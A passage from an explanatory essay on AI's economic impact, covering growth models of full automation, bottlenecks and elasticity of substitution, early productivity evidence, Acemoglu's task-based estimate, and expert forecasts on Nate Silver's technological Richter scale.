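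Automating most labour would be too large a change for the share rule to estimate reliably. The rule could give far too low a figure, because AI would turn labour into something that factories can build, or too high a figure, because any work that AI could not do would stay scarce and limit the gains from automating the rest. Much of economists' disagreement about general AI is over which effect would be stronger.

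### Labour that factories can build

A bakery that doubles its ovens but not its bakers will not double its bread. The same is true of whole economies. People can invest in more machines every year, but each new machine has fewer workers to run it, so growth from machinery alone fades. If AI systems and robots could do the bakers' work, the owner could double the ovens and the bakers together and get twice as much bread. Economists call this constant returns to scale. An economy in which machines did all the work would grow at this rate:

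growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

The saving rate is the share of income that people invest in new capital, which here includes AI systems and robots. Depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose people save 25% of their income and 5% of capital wears out each year. If each dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, a little less than in the United States today, the economy grows by about 3% a year (0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05). If each dollar of capital produces a dollar of output, the economy grows by 20% a year.

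Full automation therefore does not guarantee fast growth. The 20% figure depends on AI replacing people cheaply. If AI workers cost so much to build that a dollar of capital produces no more than it does now, the economy grows at about its usual rate.

Better ideas change the picture, because they raise the output from each dollar of capital. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that the growth of ideas then enters the formula twice. It adds to growth directly, and it also makes all later investment more productive. If ideas improve by 2% a year and a dollar of capital starts by producing 33 cents, growth speeds up like this:

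| Years after full automation | Yearly output from $1 of capital | Growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.33 | 5% |
| 35 | $0.67 | 14% |
| 70 | $1.33 | 30% |

Growth becomes explosive in this example even though ideas never improve faster than before. If a dollar of capital produced a dollar of output from the start, growth would take 14 years to reach 30%, instead of 70 years.

If AI also does all the research, a larger economy can pay for more AI researchers, so ideas also improve faster. In the equations that Aghion and colleagues use, output then becomes infinite at a definite date. As with Roodman's curve, this shows only that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it. Growiec and Prettner instead think growth in a fully automated economy would rise towards 20 to 30% a year, the rate at which computing power has historically grown.

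### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments for and against economic growth of 30% a year or more. It finds that standard growth models generally predict such growth if AI can cheaply replace people in most or all tasks, because labour is the one major input that investors cannot increase across the whole economy by spending more. Unlike fusion reactors, for example, such AI would remove that limit.

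One version of the argument relies on research. Bloom and colleagues estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about a quarter. If doubling all workers and machines also doubles the output of goods, then doubling workers, machines and research effort together multiplies output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. The extra output pays for the next doubling, which comes sooner than the last. Growth would still accelerate if doubling workers and machines less than doubled output on its own, as long as it raised output by a factor of at least 1.6.

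Another version needs no new ideas at all, only cheap AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap, using American figures for capital and labour. Growth exceeds 30% a year if:

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu took a middle estimate of how much computation a human brain does and priced it at what AI chips cost in 2023, which gave about $15,000 for each AI worker. At that price, a saving rate of 20%, which many Western countries have reached, is enough for explosive growth. But the brain might do ten times as much computation as the middle estimate. An AI worker would then cost $150,000, and explosive growth would be unlikely at 2023 prices. Erdil and Besiroglu expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, which would cancel out a tenfold error in a little over eight years.

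These models explain some of the past reasonably well, including why world growth slowed when population growth did. But nobody has observed an economy in which investors could build workers, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that using the models this far outside experience adds a lot of uncertainty. They describe a 2001 model by Hanson in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40% after machines take over most jobs. They also describe a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, which tentatively gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century, provided that sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

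### Weak links

All of these results weaken if AI cannot do everything. Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. Extra wheels cannot make up for a missing engine, so in car-making the elasticity between wheels and engines is close to 0. If the elasticity between tasks is 1 or more, unlimited amounts of some tasks would give unlimited output. If it is below 1, the tasks that remain scarce, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, cap output.

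With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling has a simple form. If AI makes tasks that account for a share s of all spending completely free, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − s)

If nothing else changed, automating half of all work would double output, and automating 90% would raise it tenfold. But workers would probably move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If 90% of tasks were automated and all the displaced workers moved to the other 10%, each of those tasks would have ten times as much labour, and Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output would rise 100-fold.

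| Share of work that AI makes free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.5, and freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The gain from free AI labour in 90% of tasks could be far smaller or far larger than the tenfold rise in world income per person between 1800 and 2000, depending on the elasticity and on how easily workers can change jobs. The figures in the last column are the least realistic, because they assume that an accountant who loses their job would be as good an electrician as anyone else. They also assume unlimited AI. If AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

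Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, the average estimate for capital and labour in a survey of the research. They argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower still, because firms can also change which tasks they give to machines. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti also point out that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share of their income on it.

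This is good evidence about computers, but they could do only a narrow range of tasks. General AI could also do many of the tasks that used to be weak links for computers. The elasticity might stay the same while the number of weak links fell sharply.

### Simulated growth paths

Aghion and colleagues show how automation could continue indefinitely without accelerating economic growth. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Almost all tasks are eventually automated, yet growth settles at a steady rate and labour still earns about two-thirds of income. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend little on them, as has happened with food. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending.

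In another of their simulations, machines also improve by 2% a year, and automation proceeds just fast enough to keep labour's share of income constant. Growth then rises for 150 years, until the simulation halts automation. A third simulation alternates thirty years of automation with thirty years of pause, and its results look roughly like recent American history. Similar models can produce steady growth, accelerating growth or long waves, and Aghion and colleagues say economists do not yet know enough about automation to choose between them.

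Jones and Tonetti tried to narrow the range with historical data. They estimate that if American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the US would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023, even if existing machines had kept improving. They then simulated the future in two ways.

| Assumption about machines | Yearly growth in income per person | Outcome |
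|---|---|---|
| They improve as fast as in American business as a whole | 2% at first, 2.5% by 2075 | Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend |
| They improve as fast as in the computer industry | 4.2% at first, over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 | Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

If machines improve more slowly, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether AI eventually does every task or permanently leaves 3% to people. If they improve faster, growth explodes, but only after about four decades.

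These simulations rest on uncertain historical estimates. No statistics show which tasks firms had automated in 1950, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the evidence that machines improved much faster than workers nearly disappears. The simulation based on American business as a whole also assumes that AI will continue past patterns. That makes it a sensible forecast for AI that resembles earlier automation, but it is of little use for predicting the effects of general AI, which would take over many tasks in a short time.

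Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects on these grounds. It cites a version of the simulations in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest case. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey also thinks the two camps differ largely because economists take bottlenecks so seriously.

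Weak links also make slow growth hard to interpret. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first half of all work doubles output, and so does going from 90% to 95%. If AI took over tasks at a constant rate, growth would be modest for most of the period and then very fast. Little growth after AI had automated half of all tasks would therefore not show that automating the rest would add little.

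AI could be dangerous before it can do every task. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damage to a single link can be very costly. For example, someone could use an AI that was superhuman at software but poor at everything else to attack the financial system.

### Nine objections and their weight

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine reasons why AI that could replace most workers might not cause explosive growth. They judged five "unlikely" to prevent it: regulation; shortages of land, energy or machinery; automation that takes many decades; AI that can't be trusted to do as intended; and statistics that miss the gains. They judged the other four "very unlikely" to prevent it: research becoming too hard; people insisting on human-made goods; AI resembling earlier technologies, which did not speed up growth; and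 limits set by the laws of physics.

Even if each of the five obstacles had only a 15% chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of them would prevent it, assuming the chances were independent. The true figure would be lower because the obstacles are related, and AI that is good at solving problems would help to overcome several of them at once. Erdil and Besiroglu think that if general AI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and they consider estimates below 20% unreasonably low.

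The objection that automation may be slow matters because the growth rate depends heavily on how long automation takes. Suppose full automation would eventually raise output 10,000-fold. If that took 80 years, output would grow about 12% a year, which is extraordinary but not explosive. If it took 35 years, growth would be about 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think the process could hardly take longer than 30 to 40 years, based on forecasts of how quickly computing power and software will improve. Those forecasts are better evidence of when AI could do the work than of when firms would adopt it.

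### Land, energy and machinery

AI cannot make more land, which could limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that towns and buildings cover only about 1.5% of the world's habitable land, and that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use. Even if every extra unit of output needed as much land and energy as it does today, the economy could grow nearly a hundredfold. Explosive growth of 30% a year would reach that limit in about 17 years, unless AI also found ways to use land and energy more efficiently.

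That reply concerns total supply, but shortages could appear much earlier in particular places. Empty land in Siberia does not help a firm that needs to be near its customers, and industry cannot use sunlight for power until someone builds the panels and power lines. Growiec and Prettner list energy, grid quality, cooling and the limits on shrinking chips as factors that could slow AI. They reply that enough investment could overcome some of these, and their model assumes that energy will not limit growth. This assumption is reasonable in a model of what growth is worth, but it cannot show that enough energy would be available.

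The speed of construction may limit growth more than the supply of resources does. To grow by 30% a year, an economy has to add about 30% to its factories, power stations and data centres every year. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached 15% at its peak, so explosive growth would need only twice the best pace on record, and AI would help to achieve it. But China was largely copying technology that already existed elsewhere, and it could move hundreds of millions of workers from farms to factories. An AI economy would also have a large supply of new workers, in its case AIs, but it would have no more advanced economy to copy.

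Newer models are designed to include these costs. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, links growth in computing power to task automation and economic growth. In the model, investors choose how much to spend, and rapid expansion is more expensive than gradual expansion. Users can change the assumptions and see how the path of growth changes.

### Regulation

Governments could stop AI from doing some jobs or require people to supervise it. If the law required a doctor to sign off on every medical decision, doctors' time would limit how many decisions could be made, however good the AI was. Governments could also restrict the training of large models, which is easier to police while it needs huge data centres.

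Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last, because a country that allowed AI to work freely could become far richer and stronger than its rivals. They expect regulation to look more like nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the rules that held back nuclear power. They cite England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out of the country, and the government had abandoned the restrictions by the 1840s.

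England's example fits the question poorly, because England was trying to keep its machines from foreigners, not to stop its own factories from using them. Rules about who may practise medicine or law at home have lasted much longer, partly because the people they protect defend them. A better argument is that the cost of keeping such rules would rise as AI improved. A country might accept being 2% poorer to keep human judges and doctors, but not being ten times poorer.

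### Demand

People may want some services only from other people. Computers have long played better chess than any human, but audiences still watch human tournaments. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that even if humans had to do a quarter of all tasks for this reason, and the elasticity were only one third, output could rise eightfold. If that happened over a decade, growth would average 23% a year.

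There is also a limit to how much one person can consume. Population growth adds consumers as well as workers, but doubling the number of AI workers means the same people have to want twice as much. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the rich, using existing technology, already consume many times more than the average person, so raising everyone to their standard would multiply output many times over. However, some of what the rich buy is naturally scarce, such as a house with the best view in the city.

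A more immediate worry is that people who lose their jobs stop spending. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, describes an extreme scenario in which GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Total pay is then 0.45 × 1.32, or 59% of what GDP would have been without AI, compared with 60% without AI, so nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital.

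Their model leaves out the possibility that lay-offs reduce spending and so cause more lay-offs. Such a recession could delay the gains but need not prevent them, because owners can spend or invest their income, and governments can tax it and give it to people who will spend it. The growth formula for an automated economy requires only that someone keeps investing.

### Labour or research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will bring more benefit by automating ordinary work than by automating research, which AI companies often present as the main benefit. Americans spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about a fifth of that growth, or 0.4 percentage points, to public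 and private research. Investment in machines and buildings accounts for about half, and better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge account for much of the rest.

The figure of a fifth is probably too low. Investment in more of the same machines soon runs into diminishing returns, so much of it pays off only because researchers have invented better ones. By Erdil and Barnett's own numbers, research accounts for half of the growth in total factor productivity. If research is also responsible for half of the investment, it accounts for nearly half of all growth in output per hour. Erdil and Barnett anticipate a version of this reply, pointing out that even if research caused all the growth in total factor productivity, a 1% rise in research spending would add about 0.3% to output, while a 1% rise in labour would add about 0.6%.

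They also expect research to be hard to automate completely. They judged that only six of 14 tasks done by medical scientists require just abstract reasoning, and only one of those six is among the five most important. The other eight include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. AI that could do all 14 could also do most other jobs, so they think AI would reach ordinary workplaces before it fully automated research.

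*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most other work instead. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them could be worthwhile even if the AI is expensive. Their work depends on a few excellent ideas, so an AI that often makes mistakes can still be useful, unlike in surgery. Few laws restrict who may do the work, and AI companies understand it better than any other job. The reply adds that a country might gain more power from automating research on chips and weapons than from automating shops and offices, even if the latter add more to GDP.

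Each side is right by its own standard. Automating ordinary labour would save more money than automating research, because ordinary labour makes up much more of the economy. Automating research would do more to advance further invention, and some of its benefits, such as a cure for a disease, are worth far more to people than they add to GDP. The order in which AI takes over jobs is a separate question, and the reply's reasons apply much better to writing software than to laboratory science.

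Automating research and automating labour more broadly also support each other. Erdil and Barnett accept that AI that did all research but no other work would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth. They also expect a much larger economy to improve technology through practice and investment, and to build the equipment that experiments need. If physical work limits the pace of research, automating that work may do more for science than adding AI scientists.

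### With and without robots

General AI could arrive before robots that can do most physical work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive labour earns about a third of GDP. If AI did all of this labour at no cost, and nothing else changed, output would rise by less than 20% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3, and by 50% if it were 0.5. Past general-purpose technologies raised output per hour by perhaps 10 to 35%, so at the lower figure, general AI without robots would raise output roughly as much as electricity did.

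Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* reaches higher figures. Barnett used an AI model to classify the tasks in American jobs and found that people could do 34% of those tasks from home. With an elasticity of 0.5, free remote work multiplies output by 1 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.5. Barnett also assumes that half of the displaced workers move to jobs that need a physical presence, which increases the labour available there by about a quarter. Together, the two effects would multiply GDP by about 1.9, which is growth of about 7% a year over ten years.

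Barnett thinks the elasticity of substitution between remote and physical work is much higher, and with a value of 10, GDP grows more than tenfold. The evidence comes largely from the pandemic, when about a third of American workers switched to working from home and GDP fell by only about 9%. But most of them kept doing the same jobs, which shows that many tasks do not need an office but not that more remote work can replace a plumber. Even if remote and physical work were easy to substitute in 2020, that would be weak evidence about an economy with 100 or 1,000 times as much remote work, where the easy substitutions would already have been made. The estimate that GDP doubles is therefore easier to defend than the tenfold rise.

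Korinek and colleagues also leave out robots, and use an elasticity of 0.5. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP is growing by 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Pay is 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs than it would be without AI, and 34% higher in other jobs because physical work now limits output. They give no probability for this scenario. In their modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is only 1.6% higher than without AI. The extreme scenario shows that AI confined to cognitive work could produce very fast growth for a few years as it spreads. Without robots, that growth would slow once AI had taken over the work it could do.

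Capable robots would remove this limit. Factories could then produce physical labour too, and the formula for a fully automated economy would begin to apply. General AI could then change the growth rate itself, as the Industrial Revolution did, and would rank well above electricity.

Robots would have to be cheap for this to happen. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $15,000 for an AI worker covers only computing and electricity, and they estimate that an industrial robot of the kind that welds cars costs about $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, their condition for explosive growth would require people to save more than 80% of their income. Replacing today's workers once would be much easier. At that price, robots for half of the 165 million jobs in the United States would cost about $8 trillion, less than two years of the country's capital investment. But explosive growth needs the number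 of robots to keep rising by about 30% a year.

General AI could help lower the price of robots, since designing robots and their factories is cognitive work. High pay for physical jobs would also give firms a strong reason to buy them. People would still have to build the first factories and test the robots in homes and hospitals, at ordinary human speed. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will still do some physical tasks, such as rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

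## Present-day AI: measured effects and expert rankings

Nobody has built the systems described in models of full automation. The AI in use in 2026 can do only part of the work those systems would do, but economists have started measuring its effects, as they did with steam, electricity and computers. It has spread quickly and clearly helps in some workplaces, but its effect on national productivity is hard to separate from other changes since the pandemic.

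### How widely people use it

Surveys of American businesses give very different rates of AI adoption. Baily and colleagues report that about 17% of firms in a Census Bureau survey used AI in March 2026, compared with 88% in a survey by the consultancy McKinsey a few months earlier. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 firms, very few of them large, while McKinsey mostly hears from big corporations. Much of the gap is probably because large firms use AI more.

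In late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, 50% of American workers told Gallup they had used AI at work, but only 13% said they used it every day. Electric motors supplied 11% of factory power in 1904, more than twenty years after Edison's first power stations. Daily AI use is the fairer figure to compare with this, because factories had to buy and install motors, while a worker who has asked a chatbot one question counts as a user. Even daily use doesn't show how much of the work AI does.

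### What it saves at work

Syverson finds a few case studies of AI in particular businesses convincing. In the best known, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant solved about 15% more problems an hour. New and less skilled agents gained the most, and the best agents gained very little.

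Studies of many jobs find smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations that AI seemed likely to affect. Those who used chatbots saved about 3% of their working time, with no detectable change in their pay or hours. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries, and more than 80% said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

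Language models are unusually well suited to answering customers' questions, but most jobs mix such tasks with others that AI can't do. The Danish surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could work for hours by themselves.

These results allow a rough estimate of the social saving from present-day AI. If half of all workers save 3% of their time, and pay makes up about 60% of national income, the saving is:

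0.5 × 0.03 × 0.6 ≈ 0.9% of national income

If only the daily users benefit, but each saves 15%, the result is similar:

0.13 × 0.15 × 0.6 ≈ 1.2% of national income

Both figures leave out what firms pay for AI, and hold only if workers use the time they save productively. A saving of around 1% would be six or seven times what superconductors might save in electricity, and about as much as Ford's production line saved in 1916. It would be well below Fogel's upper limit of 4.7% for American rail freight.

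### The latest American productivity figures

Output per hour at American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and the bureau's first estimate for this one was 3.6%. Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous twelve years but barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947. In manufacturing, output per hour fell slightly over the past year.

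*US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) suggests that higher productivity could explain why employers added only about 63,000 jobs a month in the same quarter while the economy grew quickly. Economists and policymakers expect heavy spending on AI to bring significant productivity gains, but this forecast does not explain the latest figures.

Syverson doubts that AI started the acceleration, which he dates to mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Investment in AI was still small, and Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased. But AI could be contributing now, and Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer growth stays elevated.

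Syverson also tested whether productivity had sped up most in the sectors that use AI most, such as information and finance. He found that it had, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, because its productivity sped up a lot even though it uses little AI. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong, but Syverson warns that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit the pattern is poor statistics.

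Bontadini and colleagues estimate a larger effect. They calculate that making and using software accounted for half of American productivity growth between 2017 and 2024, and for half of its acceleration from 0.8% to 2% a year. They link this to progress in language models after 2017. But their figures cover all software, and few businesses used language models before 2023, so the calculation is better evidence that software is important than that AI is.

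Annual growth rose from 1.5% in the 2010s to the 2.2% that Syverson measures since mid-2022. If AI caused the whole rise, it would be adding 0.7 percentage points a year, which is more than steam added at its peak in Britain and about half of the acceleration during the computer boom of 1995 to 2004. After ten years, income per person would be 7% higher than without AI. AI's true contribution is probably smaller, given the timing. It could be larger only if growth from other sources has slowed, as Baily and colleagues suspect may be happening with earlier kinds of machine learning.

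### Acemoglu's estimate and its inputs

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used a version of the share rule to estimate what AI would add to American productivity over ten years. He started from the tasks that language models, with suitable software, could help with, which made up about 20% of the economy. He assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of these within ten years, and that AI would cut the cost of doing them by about 14%. Early experiments had found savings of about 27% on labour, which is only part of the cost. The gain in total factor productivity is then:

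0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.12 percentage points a year to labour productivity, including the effect of the investment that higher productivity attracts. This is the lowest of the forecasts that Bontadini and colleagues mention. The highest, from McKinsey, is 3.5 points.

Economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used the same method with different inputs. Bontadini and colleagues' simplified version of the calculation yields 0.18 points a year before any extra investment, nearly three times Acemoglu's equivalent figure.

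| Source of the inputs | Tasks AI could help with | Share of these that firms automate | Cut in cost | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.7% |
| OECD economists | 30% | 20% | 30% | 1.8% |
| Illustration with higher inputs | 50% | 50% | 30% | 7.5% |

All three of Acemoglu's inputs have probably risen since 2024. His 20% figure came from 2023 judgements about whether a language model could halve the time a task takes when combined with software that mostly did not yet exist. Developers have since built much of that software, including agents that write, test and correct code. An agent that completes a whole task also saves more labour than a chatbot that helps with part of it.

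The share of tasks worth automating depends on the price of computing. Baily and colleagues compare a $349 graphics chip from 2007 with a $299 chip from 2024 that does about 50 times as many calculations per second, making each calculation almost 60 times cheaper. Up to 2024, better methods also halved the cost of training a given model about every eight months.

Because the method multiplies its inputs, moderate increases in all of them produce a much larger result. The higher inputs in the table are only illustrative, but they give about 0.75 points a year, close to the entire recent acceleration. Acemoglu's figure was a sensible estimate for the chatbots of 2023, but it did not cover general AI.

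The method also counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work, so it would miss gains like those from redesigning factories around electric motors.

### The case that AI is a general-purpose technology

Such missing benefits are most likely if AI is a general-purpose technology. An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, finds early signs that generative AI meets all three criteria for one. According to the paper, the largest gains are likely to come from further inventions that AI prompts, and they may not come soon.

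Baily and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and give examples of such inventions. ChatGPT was one, because it let anyone use a kind of model that had previously required some programming. Other companies have since added AI to office software, built agents that handle medical paperwork, and made tools that help robots navigate.

The evidence is strongest that AI is improving and weakest that it is changing work outside the technology industry. In May 2026, 31% of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills, compared with 7% across all sectors. Most of the inventions on the list are new forms of AI or new ways to reach it, whereas electricity's largest benefits came when manufacturers in other industries rebuilt their factories. Baily and colleagues call it an open question whether firms will reorganise in this way. They also warn that companies are building data centres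 because they expect enormous demand, and that similar forecasts have done great damage when they proved wrong.

### Silver's technological Richter scale

Most public rankings of AI are forecasts, unlike productivity figures, which describe its effects so far. These rankings are now commonly expressed on Nate Silver's technological Richter scale. As thezvi quotes it, the scale runs from a half-formed idea in the shower at level 1, through a successful product such as Cool Ranch Doritos at level 5, to inventions that change the planet.

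| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A contender for technology of the year | Post-it notes, the video recorder |
| 7 | A leading technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | A contender for technology of the century | Electricity, cars, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions in history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
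| 10 | The start of a new epoch for humanity and the planet | The rise of humans to dominance, or AI taking that position from them |

Silver modeled his scale on the earthquake scale, so inventions at each level are ten times as powerful as those one level below and about a tenth as common.

An earthquake releases a definite amount of energy, but inventions have no equivalent measure, so "ten times as powerful" has no fixed meaning. People can compare inventions and still disagree about their levels. Silver puts the microwave oven at 6 and the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked readers to compare the blockchain with level 6 inventions, it lost badly. In another of his polls, electricity easily beat the internet and cars, although all three are at level 8.

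The scale also doesn't measure whether a change is good. Silver gives level 10 about even odds of turning out very well or very badly, and Mowshowitz thinks a bad outcome is more likely. Someone who gives AI a high score may therefore be very hopeful or very afraid.

### What experts expect by 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used the scale to ask how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events.

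On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 (electricity's level), 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. This amounts to a 70% chance that AI would at least match electricity and a 35% chance that it would surpass it. Superforecasters gave similar answers (34%, 23% and 8.5%), while the public expected less.

All three groups raised their average forecasts for AI over nine months. The average rose from level 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Most participants changed their forecasts only slightly, but 11% lowered theirs by more than a full level.

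The average of 8.06, about the level of electricity, is misleading because it averages levels rather than impacts. If each level is ten times as powerful as the one below, AI's expected impact is much larger than that average indicates.

| Level | Experts' probability | Impact, with level 8 as 1 | Probability × impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | 30% | 0.1 or less | 0.03 or less |
| 8 | 35% | 1 | 0.35 |
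| 9 | 24% | 10 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 11% | 100 | 11 |

The last column adds up to nearly 14, so the experts' probabilities imply an expected impact about 14 times that of electricity. Four-fifths of it comes from the 11% chance of level 10. Probably few of the experts had this calculation in mind, and the result depends almost entirely on Silver's factor of ten, which nobody has measured. But it shows how someone can consider electricity the most likely comparison and still think the less likely outcomes matter more.

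The panel's ratings for 2040 mostly concern AI that falls short of general AI, because the experts thought general AI was unlikely by then. The institute also asked them about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039.

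The panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a new Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours.

### Whether AI could stop at level 9

Mowshowitz thinks the experts' second most likely outcome, level 9, could not last. He argues that any AI good enough for level 9 would probably either already be smarter than people or be able to help build AI that was. Level 10 would soon follow, since humans would then share the planet with something more capable than themselves. He also argues that the models of 2024, with modest and nearly certain improvements, would reach about 8.5 once people made full use of them. He calls this the disappointing case, in which AI is "only internet big".

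Agriculture stayed at level 9 for thousands of years, but it could not improve itself. The argument therefore applies only to technologies that can, and it is open to the same doubts as Good's intelligence explosion. AI might do most office work and a good deal of research, which would surely put it at level 9, but it could stay there for decades if laboratories, factories and chip supplies kept further progress slow. The experts' 24% does not contradict Mowshowitz either, because they were asked only about 2040, and some may expect AI to reach level 10 a few years later.

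More usefully, he asks people who doubt the dangers of AI to say which level they expect. Someone who predicts an 8 and someone who predicts a 10 may agree about how dangerous a 10 would be, in which case they should be arguing about what AI will be able to do.

### Where a room-temperature superconductor would fall

The scale allows a rough comparison of the superconductor with AI if cost savings are used as a proxy for impact. If a 20% rise in output per hour, typical of past general-purpose technologies, counts as level 8, then 2% is level 7 and 0.2% is level 6.

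| Technology | Gain | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| Room-temperature superconductor, electricity savings only | 0.15% | 6 |
| Room-temperature superconductor, with many further uses | 1% | 6.7 |
| AI in use today | About 1% | 6.7 |
| A superconductor as important as electricity | 20% | 8 |

A different starting point would move every row up or down together. The gaps between rows are more reliable, and they put the superconductor one or two levels below electricity unless people find uses far larger than any now known. Silver's scale measures effects on society. Physicists might reasonably rank the material much higher as science, and its discovery would certainly win a Nobel Prize.

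On these figures, present-day AI matches an optimistic estimate for the superconductor. The experts' much higher rankings for AI therefore depend on AI improving and being used more widely over the next fourteen years.

### AI as "normal technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is the best-known case against the highest rankings. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so their view is compatible with level 8. They reject treating AI as a separate species, an independent and possibly superintelligent being, which they find in both the most hopeful and the most fearful predictions. They present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

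The prediction rests on the difference between inventing a technology and using it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan separates the invention of new methods, such as language models, from the products that companies build with them and from the slower process in which people adopt those products and adapt to them. A high test score shows progress in the first stage but is weak evidence that a product is useful. This account fits the finding that 50% of American workers have tried AI but only 13% use it daily, and it also fits the history of electric motors.

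*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by the blogger oliviahelens, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises a better objection. Its writer understands Narayanan to expect gradual progress over the next few decades towards systems that resemble general AI and can replace people in much of what they do. If that is his view, the writer argues, "normal" is the wrong word. When electricity replaced muscles and candles, people moved to work that needed their brains. It is less clear what work they would move to if machines did that too.

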